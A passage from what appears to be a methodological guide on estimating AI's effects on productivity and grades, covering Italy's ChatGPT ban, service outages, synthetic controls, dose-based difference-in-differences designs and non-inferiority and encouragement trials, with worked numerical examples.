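If the firm repeated the rollout in the same way today, it would have a different control group. Suppose the assistant again raises an agent from 2.0 to 2.3 problems an hour, but a free chatbot would raise the same agent to 2.2. If all the agents already use the chatbot, the firm would measure a gain of 0.1. That is the right figure for deciding whether to buy the assistant, but it is a third of the 0.3 gain over using no AI.

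The result is harder to interpret if agents start using the chatbot while they wait. The first agents to get the assistant would then appear to gain 0.3 and the last ones 0.1, as if the assistant were getting worse. Waiting agents would sit next to colleagues who had AI, so they would have a reason to look for their own and someone to show them how to use it. Anyone repeating the study should therefore log waiting agents' chatbot use each month.

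### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Governments and technical failures sometimes cut off people's access to AI they already use. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. The ban was sudden and unrelated to Italian programmers' work, so researchers could compare those programmers' activity on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with that of programmers in neighbouring countries.

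Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the ban was still in force. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program on a given day fell by about half over the first two working days, then recovered. Users without an affiliation showed no significant change, and neither did three broader measures of activity. The 50% drop amounts to roughly 23 fewer releases over the two days, because the sample included about 960 Italians with an affiliation and only about 2.4% of such users released something on a given day.

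Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their earlier paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which compared the Monday to Thursday before the ban with the Monday to Thursday after it. They found no significant change in overall output. But less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from an average of 23%. Other programmers also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Experienced users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for improvements).

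Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't easily correct. Two placebo tests support the claim that the ban caused the changes. The pattern disappeared when the researchers pretended that the ban had begun a week earlier, or in the week before Easter 2022. But the effect on beginners peaked after two days and then shrank, and a chatbot from early 2023 is a poor guide to what today's models do for beginners.

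In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. They found that Italians produced 6.4% less during the ban and took up fewer new programming languages.

| | First analysis (2023) | Second analysis (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
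| Part of the ban covered | Five working days | Four working days | Four weeks |
| Measure | Any release that day | Any output that day | Amount of output each week |
| Result | Down by half for two days | No clear change | Down 6.4% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effect because software projects take weeks. That is plausible, but the studies also covered different countries and used different measures, so duration may not explain the whole disagreement. For example, a count of active days would not change if a programmer wrote half as much code each day.

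One of the longer study's results is hard to attribute to ChatGPT access. Bonabi and colleagues report that getting ChatGPT back increased knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. But based on their equation, this figure should compare the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. The rise could come from people catching up on postponed reviews, or from a trend in Italy that differed from those in France and Portugal.

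Many Italians tried to get around the ban. The simplest way was a VPN, a service that makes a computer appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the first week, the number of Italians connecting through hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by nearly 10%. Programmers could also switch to GitHub's assistant, Copilot, which the ban did not affect.

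These workarounds raise the implied effect on each programmer who lost access. Suppose that 30% of Italian programmers used ChatGPT and half of them found a way around the ban. Use would have fallen by 15 percentage points, so a 6.4% drop in total output implies that those who lost access produced about 43% less (6.4% / 0.15). That would be a very large effect for a four-month-old chatbot, so either many more programmers relied on it or something else reduced Italian output.

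Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their estimates as a lower bound because some people kept their access. The estimates are a lower bound only if getting around the ban took no time. In their first paper, they attributed the fall in releases to the hours programmers spent looking for a workaround. If so, the ban reduced output partly by creating extra work.

### What a short interruption measures

Outages are more common than bans. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 failures since the start of 2025 at 30 providers of AI and related services, and combined it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which people run automated trading programs. The blockchain records when someone releases a new program and when existing programs trade.

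| Day | People releasing a new trading program, relative to normal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of an eight-hour outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

On the day of the outage, a third fewer people than usual released a program. Over all four days the shortfall was about 15%, because some of the delayed releases seem to have come on the last day. That estimate is uncertain, with an interval from almost zero to 31%. Programs already in use kept trading normally, so a general disruption of the blockchain is an unlikely explanation.

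A study that stopped at the end of the outage would therefore have counted postponed work as lost. Someone who expects the service back that afternoon can answer emails until then. They can also switch to another company's model, and Wu's data can't show how many did. A study of an outage at one provider measures the effect of losing that provider, which may be much smaller than the effect of losing AI altogether.

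The timing of outages isn't random either. Among failures with a stated cause, 19% came from too much demand. If services fail when programmers are busiest, the extra work on those days can hide part of the drop. Wu adjusts for the month and the day of the week, which accounts for regular busy periods but not a sudden rush.

Even a perfectly timed interruption would affect people who have already used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined chats during outages of the support agents' assistant, including one caused by an engineer's stress test. With the assistant working, agents finished chats about 10% to 15% faster than before they had it. During outages, they were still 15% to 25% faster than before they had it.

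The agents seem to have learned from the assistant. During outages one month after getting it, they were little faster than they had been originally, but during outages after three months they were clearly faster. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely kept their speed during outages, and those who had mostly ignored them showed no gain. Outages were rare and may have affected unusual chats, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But a researcher who compared only outage hours with ordinary hours would have concluded that the assistant saved no time.

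But an interruption overstates what AI has added for people who have lost skills by relying on it. It also differs from a world without AI, in which firms would have hired and trained people differently and nobody would be waiting for the service to come back.

Italy banned ChatGPT only four months after its release, so users had little time to gain or lose skills before the ban. The same ban today would interrupt years of habit and could have a much larger effect, even if the chatbot had not improved since then.

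### Building a synthetic control

Sometimes only one country, region or firm changes its access to AI, and no other resembles it closely enough to serve as a control. The economist Alberto Abadie and co-authors developed a method that combines several imperfect matches into a better one, called a synthetic control.

In a hypothetical example, a region pays for AI assistants in all its firms from year 4. Researchers list comparison regions without such a scheme, then weight them so that their average matches the treated region's past as closely as possible. The table shows an index of output per hour.

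| Region | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated region | 60 | 63 | 64 | 76 | |
| Hill | 66 | 66 | 70 | 72 | 0.4 |
| Lake | 56 | 61 | 60 | 62 | 0.6 |
| Coast | 72 | 70 | 75 | 74 | 0 |
| Synthetic control | 60 | 63 | 64 | 66 | |

Formally, the researchers choose the weights w that minimise

Σ (treated region's outcome − Σ w × comparison region's outcome)²

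where the outer sum runs over the years before treatment and the inner one over the comparison regions. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one. These rules keep the synthetic control within the range of real regions. They also make it easy to see what it consists of, which here is two fifths Hill and three fifths Lake.

The estimated effect is the gap between the treated region and the synthetic control after the scheme starts. In year 4 the treated region reaches 76 and the synthetic control 66, so the scheme appears to have added 10 points.

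To judge whether a gap of 10 could be chance, researchers run a placebo test. They suppose that each comparison region in turn had the scheme, build a synthetic control for it from the other comparison regions, and record its gap. If these regions often show gaps of 10, the original gap is weak evidence that the scheme had an effect. It is also weak evidence if there are few regions to compare. With only three, the treated region would have the largest gap a quarter of the time by chance. Getting that below 5% takes at least 20 comparison regions.

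Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used a synthetic control in 2010 to study California's anti-smoking programme of the late 1980s. They first excluded states that had started large anti-smoking programmes of their own or sharply raised tobacco taxes. From the remaining 38, they built a synthetic California as a weighted average of five states, mostly Utah, Nevada and Montana. They estimated that by 2000 the programme had cut annual cigarette sales by about 26 packs per person. The gap between actual and synthetic sales after the programme began, relative to the gap before it, was larger for California than for any other state.

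### When the comparison regions have AI too

Removing treated units was possible with tobacco because most states had no comparable programme. It is much harder with AI because firms in Hill and Lake can buy the same assistants without a subsidy.

Suppose they end up with 60% as much exposure to AI as the treated region, and that the effect is proportional to exposure. Full exposure adds 10 points, so Hill and Lake each gain 6. In year 4 they reach 78 and 68, and the synthetic control rises from 66 to 72. The treated region is still at 76. The gap is now 4 points, although the true effect is 10:

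measured effect = true effect × (1 − comparison exposure / treated exposure) = 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4

The usual checks don't reveal the error. The synthetic control still matches the first three years perfectly because the contamination began afterwards. A placebo test won't correct the error either, and may make the treated region's gap stand out less, because placebo gaps grow if AI spreads faster in some comparison regions than in others. The same formula applies to difference-in-differences, with Paris in place of Hill and Lake.

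A researcher who knows the comparison regions' exposure can reverse the calculation, since 4 / (1 − 0.6) = 10. But the answer is sensitive to that figure. If exposure is 50%, the corrected effect is 8, and if it is 70%, it is 13.3. The correction also fails if the effect isn't proportional to exposure. If the first uses of AI are the most valuable, 60% of the exposure might bring 80% of the benefit, and a true effect of 10 would be measured as 2.

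Countries where ChatGPT is unavailable may not provide an untreated control group, because people there may use it anyway. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a program to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, and applied it to scientific papers posted online before peer review. By August 2023, it detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of them. Use was higher in countries where OpenAI prohibits access, mainly China, and the gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public.

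Part of the reason may be that scientists there need more help with English, but Bao and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Polishing abstracts is a narrow use of AI, so the result doesn't show that office workers in those countries used it as much. Still, a researcher can't assume that a country has no exposure just because its people have no legal access.

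Even with clean comparison regions, a synthetic control may fit badly. If the treated region scored 80 in the past and every other region scored below 76, no weighted average of the others could reach 80. This problem is likely for the places of most interest, such as a technology hub that adopts AI before everyone else. A good fit can also mislead, because two regions may have had the same output for a decade, one from factories and the other from offices, and then respond differently to chatbots regardless of any subsidy.

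Kreitmeir and Raschky's figures for VPN searches and Tor come from a variant called generalised synthetic control. It estimates the trends that the untreated countries share and then how strongly Italy follows each one, without requiring weights that are positive and add up to one. The comparison group was the 24 other EU countries in their data.

The sudden jump in searches on the first working day of the ban is convincing, partly because it is so large. The smaller rise in Tor use is less convincing. The researchers fitted the model to only 15 working days of data, and the ban was already news on the last of them. The first week of the ban was also the week before Easter, which some EU countries celebrated a week later than Italy. A placebo test ranking Italy against the 24 comparison countries could not have given a p-value below 1 in 25, but the researchers used simulated errors instead.

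Contamination was a minor problem for this question because ChatGPT remained available in every other EU country, so nobody there needed to get around a ban. A study of how *gaining* ChatGPT affected Italy could not have used the same 24 countries as controls, because people in those countries could start using it at the same time as Italians.

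## Comparing heavy and light users when nobody is untreated

A synthetic control goes wrong when the comparison regions have adopted AI too, and soon every region, firm and office may have. Researchers can still compare heavy users with light ones, but they need a measure of AI use that starts at zero, called a dose, such as the share of working hours that people spend with an assistant. Labour economists make a similar comparison with national minimum wages, which apply everywhere at once but affect more workers in some regions than in others.

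### The lightest users as a control group

De Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2024), in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators When No Unit Remains Untreated*, work out when such a comparison is valid. In their design, every unit (a person, firm or region) starts with a dose of zero, and then all of them receive some treatment at the same time but in different amounts. If some doses are close enough to zero, the units that received them form a quasi-untreated group, which can serve as the control group:

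average effect per unit of dose = (average change of all units − change of the lightest users) / average dose

Suppose the consultancy gives all its offices the assistant on the same day and measures each office's dose as the share of reports its analysts write with the assistant. (All the figures for offices in this section are invented.) Scores rise by 6 points on average, but by only 2 in the offices that hardly use the assistant. The average dose is 0.4. The effect is therefore (6 − 2) / 0.4 = 10 points per unit of dose, or 4 points for the average office.

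This average gives heavy users more weight. Suppose one office has a dose of 0.2 and gains 5 points per unit of dose, while another has a dose of 0.6 and gains 15 points per unit. The first gains 1 point and the second gains 9, so they gain an average of 5 points from an average dose of 0.4. That is 12.5 points per unit, compared with a simple average of 10. If the assistant's cost rises in proportion to use, the weighted figure is the right one for deciding whether to keep it. The firm should keep it if 12.5 points are worth more than one unit of dose costs.

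The formula requires parallel trends, which here means that without AI, the lightest users' outcomes would have changed by as much as the average unit's. As in any difference-in-differences, units must also not change their behaviour in anticipation of treatment. Each unit's outcome must depend only on its own dose.

The formula also assumes that a tiny dose has only a tiny effect. This fails if merely having the assistant changes how an office works, for example because head office sets tighter deadlines for everyone with a licence. If the tighter deadlines lower the change in every office by 1 point, even in those that never open the assistant, the changes are 5 and 1 instead of 6 and 2. The formula still gives 4 points for the average office, but the true effect is 3.

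Few units have a dose of almost exactly zero, so researchers fit a line to the changes in light users' outcomes and read off its value at zero dose. Including more users makes the line less noisy but brings in people whose doses are well above zero. *Difference-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs with Quasi Untreated Groups*, a free program by Ciccia, Knau and colleagues, chooses the cut-off for light use automatically. It can also divide the effect by the total dose since the start instead of the current dose, which makes sense for AI if past use affects present skill. If offices had an average dose of 0.2 in the first year and 0.4 in the second, and ended up 4 points better off, the effect is 10 points per unit of current dose but 6.7 per unit of accumulated dose.

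The method needs a lot of data. Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many units, compared with four times for an ordinary average. In simulations by de Chaisemartin and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 89% to 92% of the time with 100 units, and 94% or 95% of the time with 2,500.

### When nobody is close to zero

Now suppose no office has a dose below 0.2. The offices at 0.2 improve by 4 points, and the average office, at 0.4, improves by 6. Nobody knows how much the offices at 0.2 would have improved without the assistant, and the data are consistent with very different answers.

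| Change without AI | Effect per unit of dose, lightest offices | Effect per unit of dose, all offices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | −10 | 0 |
| 10 | −30 | −10 |

If scores would have risen by 2 points anyway, the assistant adds 10 points per unit of dose for everyone. The offices that use it least gain 2 points from it, and the average office gains 4. If scores would have risen by 6 points anyway, the assistant lowers scores by 2 points in the offices that use it least and has no effect on average, because gains among some heavier users offset the losses.

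Parallel trends holds in every row of the table, so data from before AI can't show which row is right. De Chaisemartin and colleagues prove more generally that when no units have a dose near zero, parallel trends is compatible with any average effect, positive or negative, however large. A bigger sample doesn't help, and neither does assuming that units at every dose would have followed the same trend.

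The data do determine how much the effects differ. Shahn and Hatfield (2025) explain in *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* that if two groups both go from untreated to treated, the difference between their changes equals the difference between the treatment's effects on them. Here that difference is 6 − 4 = 2 points in every row.

To learn more, researchers have to assume something about how the effects vary. One option is to assume that the lightest users' effect per unit isn't too many times larger than the average effect. The limit is the average dose divided by the lowest dose, here 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. In the last row of the table, the lightest offices lose 30 points per unit and the average office loses 10. That ratio is 3, so the assumption excludes this row and every other case where the average effect is negative. The researcher can conclude that the assistant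 doesn't reduce scores on average, but not that it raises them by any particular amount. The assumption is more plausible when the lowest dose is small. If it were 0.02, the assumption would allow the lightest users' effect per unit to be almost 20 times the average.

Another option is to assume that the lowest dose would have the same average effect on everyone as it has on the lightest users. The effect of each unit of dose beyond the first 0.2 is then

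(6 − 4) / (0.4 − 0.2) = 10.

This is the effect of using more AI instead of less, and the effect of the first 0.2 is unknown. Perhaps every office loses 2 points while its analysts get used to the assistant, then gains 10 per unit after that. The estimate of 10 would be correct even though the average office had gained nothing overall. A manager could use it to decide whether to encourage more use, but not whether to cancel the subscription. Data from before AI can't test either assumption, because nobody was using it then.

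### Testing for a quasi-untreated group

De Chaisemartin and colleagues also provide a simple test of whether the doses run down to zero:

T = lowest dose / (second-lowest dose − lowest dose)

If doses continue all the way to zero, the distance from zero to the lowest dose should be roughly as large as the distance from the lowest dose to the next. A much larger first distance suggests that the doses stop short of zero. The test statistic T is the first distance divided by the second, and the p-value is approximately 1 / (1 + T). At the 5% level, researchers therefore reject the hypothesis that there is a quasi-untreated group if T is above 19.

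| Lowest dose | Second-lowest dose | T | p-value | Quasi-untreated group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.014 | 2.5 | 0.29 | Not rejected |
| 0.200 | 0.220 | 10 | 0.09 | Not rejected |
| 0.200 | 0.205 | 40 | 0.02 | Rejected |

The middle row shows why passing the test is weak evidence. Analysts in the office that uses AI least still write a fifth of their reports with it, which is not negligible, but the test doesn't reject. This happens easily in small samples, where the gaps between doses are wide. Researchers should therefore report the lowest doses as well as T, and explain why AI use at that level is unlikely to have had much effect.

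The test also assumes that doses vary smoothly, but people tend to round their survey answers. If the two lightest offices both report a dose of 0.05, the gap between them is zero and T is infinite, whatever their true doses are.

### Why a regression on usage can mislead

Researchers usually take the simpler approach of regressing each unit's change in outcome on its dose and interpreting the slope as the effect of one more unit of dose. This interpretation can be wrong even if parallel trends holds and AI helps everyone.

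| Office's dose | Effect per unit of dose | Points gained | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | −1/3 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 4/3 |

Each office gains 4 points, perhaps because analysts use the assistant first where it helps most and further use adds nothing. The slope is therefore zero, which makes the assistant look useless. If the office that used the assistant most had gained 3 points instead of 4, the slope would be −1.7 and the assistant would look harmful.

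The weights explain why. In the regression, each office's effect per unit gets a weight proportional to

dose × (dose − average dose),

which is negative for any office with a below-average dose. The more such an office benefits from AI, the less useful AI seems.

A regression can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose each unit of dose adds 5 points for analysts in one office and 15 for analysts in another, at any level of use. The analysts in the first office know they gain only 5 points per unit, so they use the assistant little (a dose of 0.2) and gain 1 point. Those in the second have a dose of 0.6 and gain 9 points. The regression slope is (9 − 1) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 20, which is more than either office gains per unit.

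Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, call this selection bias. To read the slope as the effect of a higher dose, researchers need to assume strong parallel trends. This means that heavy users would have changed as much as light users if both had received the same light dose, and also if neither had received any. Checking earlier trends can't distinguish this assumption from ordinary parallel trends, which covers only the no-dose case. Even if the stronger assumption holds, the regression typically gives doses near the average more weight than their share of the sample, so the slope can be a poor summary if the first or last hours of use matter most.

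The regression is safe in some cases, and de Chaisemartin and colleagues propose three checks to identify them. Researchers test for a quasi-untreated group, check that earlier trends didn't vary with dose, and test whether the average change follows a straight line as dose increases. If all three checks pass, they may use the regression, which is often more precise. The first check is essential. In the table above, the changes lie on a flat straight line, and researchers would need an office with a dose near zero to see that scores start 4 points lower.

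### A tax break and a trade deal

De Chaisemartin and colleagues tried their methods on two published studies, one of them about a 2002 US law that let firms immediately deduct about 30% of the price of new investments from their taxable income. A county's dose was the share of its workforce in industries that rely on long-lived assets, for which the tax break was worth more. Only 12 of the 2,954 counties had a dose of zero, too few to serve as the control group alone. Without those 12, T was 1.77 (p = 0.36), so they also treated the other counties with the lowest doses as quasi-untreated. They found that the law raised employment, by up to almost twice as much as the original regression suggested. However, they could check for parallel trends over only four years before the law, and their longest-run estimates need those trends to hold for about eleven years.

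The other study examined whether American industries lost jobs after the US permanently removed the threat of a sharp tariff increase on Chinese goods. The increase would have ranged from 2 to 64 percentage points across 103 industries, so none had a dose of zero. The test again didn't reject the existence of a quasi-untreated group (T = 6.15, p = 0.14), but with so few industries, the new estimates were too noisy to be useful. The ordinary regression showed large job losses, but employment trends had already varied with dose before the change. With a separate linear trend for each industry, the estimated losses were smaller and only marginally significant. That regression gave 41 of the 103 industries negative weights. The straight-line test found no sign that these weights mattered, but it may have lacked the power to detect a problem.

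Even if a study of AI in 100 firms passed every test, it probably couldn't distinguish a large effect from no effect.

### What counts as a dose of AI

Researchers usually have to estimate how much AI someone uses, whereas they can look up a tariff in the law. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to public code on GitHub. Comparing the same developers at different times, they found that output was 2.4% higher when AI wrote 30% of the functions than when it wrote none. The version published in *Science* (2026) reports a 3.6% increase, with the benefits going to experienced developers.

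That dose leaves out the use of AI to explain code or find bugs without writing any functions. Developers may also use AI more in the months when they have the most code to write, which would make AI seem to raise output more than it does. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their design isn't optimised for measuring causal effects. The program's false alarms from before AI coding tools existed didn't predict output, which is reassuring.

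Random errors in the dose flatten a regression's slope. If half of the variation in measured doses is error, the slope will be about half as steep as it should be. Hidden use can make the quasi-untreated method underestimate the effect on the average office. Suppose every office's true dose is 0.1 higher than its records show, because analysts also use chatbots on their phones. In the first example, the offices with a recorded dose of zero would improve by 3 points instead of 2, and the recorded average dose would be 0.3. The effect per unit is still (6 − 3) / 0.3 = 10, but the effect on the average office now appears to be 3 points instead of 4. The test for a quasi-untreated group can't detect this, because it uses the recorded doses.

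Some researchers rank people or firms by exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do, rather than by measured use. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) compares firms by the share of their payroll that went to such work before November 2022. Unlike measured use, this share can't have been influenced by a firm's later success with AI. But exposed firms may already have been growing faster, or may have gained from other changes, such as shifting demand for digital services after the pandemic.

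To estimate the effect of use from exposure, the study compares neighbouring exposure groups and applies the same correction as for contamination in a trial, dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in adoption rates. The adoption rates may differ very little, which makes the result unreliable. If 40% of one group and 44% of the next have adopted AI, and productivity rises by 0.4 percentage points more in the second group, the implied effect of adoption is 10%. If chance raises that 0.4 to 0.8, the implied effect is 20%.

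### Heavy users, light users and the years before AI

Heavy and light users of AI differ in ways that affect how much they gain from it. *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, a post by aleximas, notes that use is concentrated among higher-skilled, higher-income workers, and that personality, education and experience influence how people use it. These differences undermine strong parallel trends, because a skilled programmer and an occasional user probably wouldn't gain the same amount from an hour with a chatbot. They don't necessarily violate ordinary parallel trends.

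Whether a quasi-untreated group exists depends on the unit being compared. In Gallup's figures for August 2026, at least 8% of employees in every industry used AI daily, so no industry was near zero. Some firms or offices may be much closer to zero. But a firm that has almost no use for AI in 2026 may do unusual work, so its sales or wages may follow a different path from those of other firms.

Light users also read AI-written guides and work with colleagues who use AI. Suppose this adds 1 point to every office's score. The lightest offices then improve by 3 points and the average office by 7, and the formula still gives 4 points. That is the correct effect of an office's own use, but it misses the shared 1 point, so AI's total effect is 5. Competition can instead make the estimate too high. If heavy users win customers from light users, the formula overstates AI's value because it treats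 the light users' losses as something that would have happened to everyone without AI.

Finally, researchers need data from before AI, when every dose was zero. De Chaisemartin and colleagues' results would also apply if all units had started at the same positive dose, but that is unlikely with AI. A firm that began recording AI use in 2024 would already have had heavy and light users. An office whose dose then rose from 0.5 to 0.6 would count as a heavy user, even though most of any effect would have occurred before the records began. Individuals are often unsuitable units because they have no data from before AI. A student who started university in 2025, for example, has no university grades from before ChatGPT, so a researcher has to follow courses or departments instead and allow for changes in who takes them.

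### Grades and exposure at one university

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* compares courses by dose, measured as the share of a course's 2019 grade that came from work students could do with AI out of an instructor's sight, such as essays and problem sets. If students were handing in AI's work as their own, grades should have risen most in the courses with the highest doses.

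Across the 1,391 courses in the regression, going from a dose of 0 to 1 raised grades by an estimated 0.010 points on a four-point scale if the pandemic's effects had vanished by 2023, and by 0.071 if they had fully persisted. (The difference between a B and a B+ is 0.3.) Only the larger estimate was statistically significant.

Only nine courses had a dose of zero, and only 14 had a dose below 0.1. The researchers also used Callaway and colleagues' method to compare courses at each dose with those nine. None of the estimated effects was positive, and the average was −0.038, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.13. The regression's intervals are much narrower because it also compares medium-dose courses with high-dose ones, but that comparison requires the strong parallel trends assumption. The assumption could fail if, for example, subjects that set many essays also differ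 in how much outside help they tolerate.

Even the nine courses were untreated only in a narrow sense, because their students sat supervised exams but could study for them with a chatbot. Suppose that relying on AI lowers grades by 0.05 points in a course with only supervised work and raises them by 0.05 points in a course with none. The regression would estimate an effect of 0.10 points, although grades in a course with the average dose of 0.53 would rise by only 0.003 points. The study therefore tests whether AI inflates grades for unsupervised work, but it can't show how AI has affected learning. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't rule out effects common to both kinds of course.

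The pandemic also makes the period before AI a poor baseline, because it moved courses online and changed how instructors graded them. The researchers used doses from 2019 to avoid this. When they used doses from 2022 instead, the lower estimate rose from 0.010 to 0.078. But many courses have changed since 2019, so the older doses don't fully describe what students faced after ChatGPT's release. The researchers also had a language model read the grading schemes from course syllabuses, and the resulting doses were off by 0.06 on average.

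The researchers' checks of earlier trends were weak. A steady difference in trends large enough to bias the estimate by 0.12 points, more than the effect they were looking for, would have gone undetected half the time. They rule out a rise of more than 0.11 points in a fully exposed course, but only if the parallel-trends assumption holds. If trends after ChatGPT's release could diverge by as much as the largest divergence before the pandemic, the effect could be anywhere from −0.53 to 0.58.

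The researchers compare their result with Chirikov's study of a Texas university, which found that grades rose by 0.12 points per unit of exposure. Chirikov measured exposure as the share of a course's tasks that involve writing or coding, which averaged 0.24. At that average, grades would rise by about 0.03 points, which matches the difference Chirikov found between courses with any such tasks and courses with none. The 0.12 figure applies to a course made up entirely of writing and coding, so 0.03 is a better guide to what happened in most courses.

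## Comparing a new system with the AI people already have

Researchers compare heavy and light users to learn the effect of using AI rather than no AI, but many decisions don't depend on that effect. A firm choosing between two assistants needs to know which one helps its analysts more, and it can find out by randomly assigning half of them to each. Similarly, when it would be unethical to withhold a drug that works, medical researchers give it to the control group as an active comparator.

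METR's pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 used this design. So did a trial described by The Hechinger Report, in which an AI tutor gave some students problems matched to their level and gave others a fixed sequence. The students who got matched problems did better on the final exam. This difference measures the effect of matching the problems, and the effect of the tutor as a whole could be much larger or much smaller.

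In an add-on trial, everyone keeps the existing treatment and a randomly chosen half also gets the new one. The trial measures the effect of adding the new treatment to the old one. If two drugs work in the same way, the second may add nothing for patients who take the first, even though it would help patients who take neither. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, added an AI tutor to ordinary maths practice software. They conclude that the tutor can help, but their best results on a later test were only marginally significant. A university that offers its own tutor to students who already use ChatGPT is also running an add-on trial.

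### When a new assistant only has to be good enough

A new drug may be worth having if it is cheaper or safer than the old one and works about as well. A non-inferiority trial tests whether any loss in effectiveness is smaller than a margin researchers set beforehand.

Suppose an earlier trial found that the consultancy's current assistant adds 6 points to analysts' scores over working unaided, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 8. (These figures are invented.) The firm would accept a cheaper assistant that keeps at least half the benefit. To be cautious, it assumes the benefit is only 4 points, so the margin is 2 points. In a new trial, analysts score 0.5 points lower with the cheaper assistant, and the interval runs from 1.5 points lower to 0.5 higher. The cheaper assistant passes because even the worst value in the interval is within the margin. It also seems to beat working unaided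 by at least 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 points, although nobody in the new trial worked unaided.

This last step relies on the constancy assumption, that the old treatment still works as well as it did when researchers tested it against a placebo. If bacteria have become resistant to an old antibiotic, a new one could match it and still be useless. The current assistant's benefit may have shrunk because unaided analysts now learn from AI-written guides. If it adds only 1 point today, a new assistant that is 1.5 points worse leaves analysts half a point below where they would be with no assistant. The benefit may also have grown, if analysts have lost the skill of working unaided. The old assistant can change too. One person planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a nominally unchanged model had started refusing more requests.

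A non-inferiority trial is also easier to pass if it is run carelessly. If hardly anyone opens either assistant, both groups get similar scores and the new assistant looks as good as the old one. The E10 guideline therefore favours adding a placebo group where that is ethical.

*StudentBench* (2026) has such a third group. It compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found the two kinds of tutoring equivalent to within 0.25 standard deviations. That margin is wide, because tutoring programmes raise results by only about 0.3 standard deviations on average, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026). If the human tutors achieved that, an AI tutor at the edge of the margin would provide only a sixth of the benefit, so the group without tutoring is essential. *StudentBench* also tested AI tutors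 individually without correcting for the number of tests. If ten tutors were all just outside the margin, the chance of wrongly finding at least one equivalent could be as high as 40%.

### Encouraging people who already have access

Sometimes researchers can't decide who has access to an AI system, but they can influence how much people use it. In an encouragement design, they randomly offer some people training, reminders or a paid subscription, and compare them with people who get no encouragement.

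For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built a study assistant for econometrics students at a Chilean university. The university's rules didn't allow him to keep anyone from using it, so before the midterm exam he emailed a random third of the students three times to recommend it. The emails raised the share who used it from 51% to 62%. Grades rose by 0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.28.

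About half of the students would have used the assistant anyway, and 38% didn't use it even after the emails. If the emails affected grades only through use, the experiment estimates the complier effect, which here is the effect of use on the remaining 11%, who would use the assistant only if emailed. Dividing 0.05 by 0.11 gives a gain of about half a standard deviation, but the estimate is extremely imprecise, with an interval from a loss of 1.6 standard deviations to a gain of 2.5.

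An encouragement design needs a huge sample if the encouragement is weak. If use differs between the groups by only 11 percentage points, detecting a complier effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 14,400 people per group, by the formula used earlier for contaminated trials.

In a survey at the final exam, 95% of the control group, who didn't use the course-specific assistant, said they studied with ChatGPT or another general AI tool. For most students, the study therefore tested whether the assistant improved on the AI they already had.

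Before that exam, Gallegos ran a second experiment, emailing some students advice on how to use the assistant as a tutor and check its answers. Grades rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and the share of students who passed rose by 13 percentage points from 65%. Use again rose by 11 points, but the emails also changed how existing users studied, so Gallegos divides the grade gain by the increase in the share of students who saw the advice (58 points) rather than by the increase in use. This gives an estimate that seeing the advice raised grades by 0.39 standard deviations. The estimate may understate the value of the advice, because about a third of the control group saw it too and classmates may have passed on some of its benefits.

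Training has the same problem as these emails, since a course on using AI may also teach people about the task. Researchers could offer the control group an equally long course on the task alone. A paid subscription is simpler, but it mostly increases use among people who already use AI. If it raises their use from five hours a week to seven, the trial measures only the value of the extra two hours.

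### What the controls used in three tutor trials

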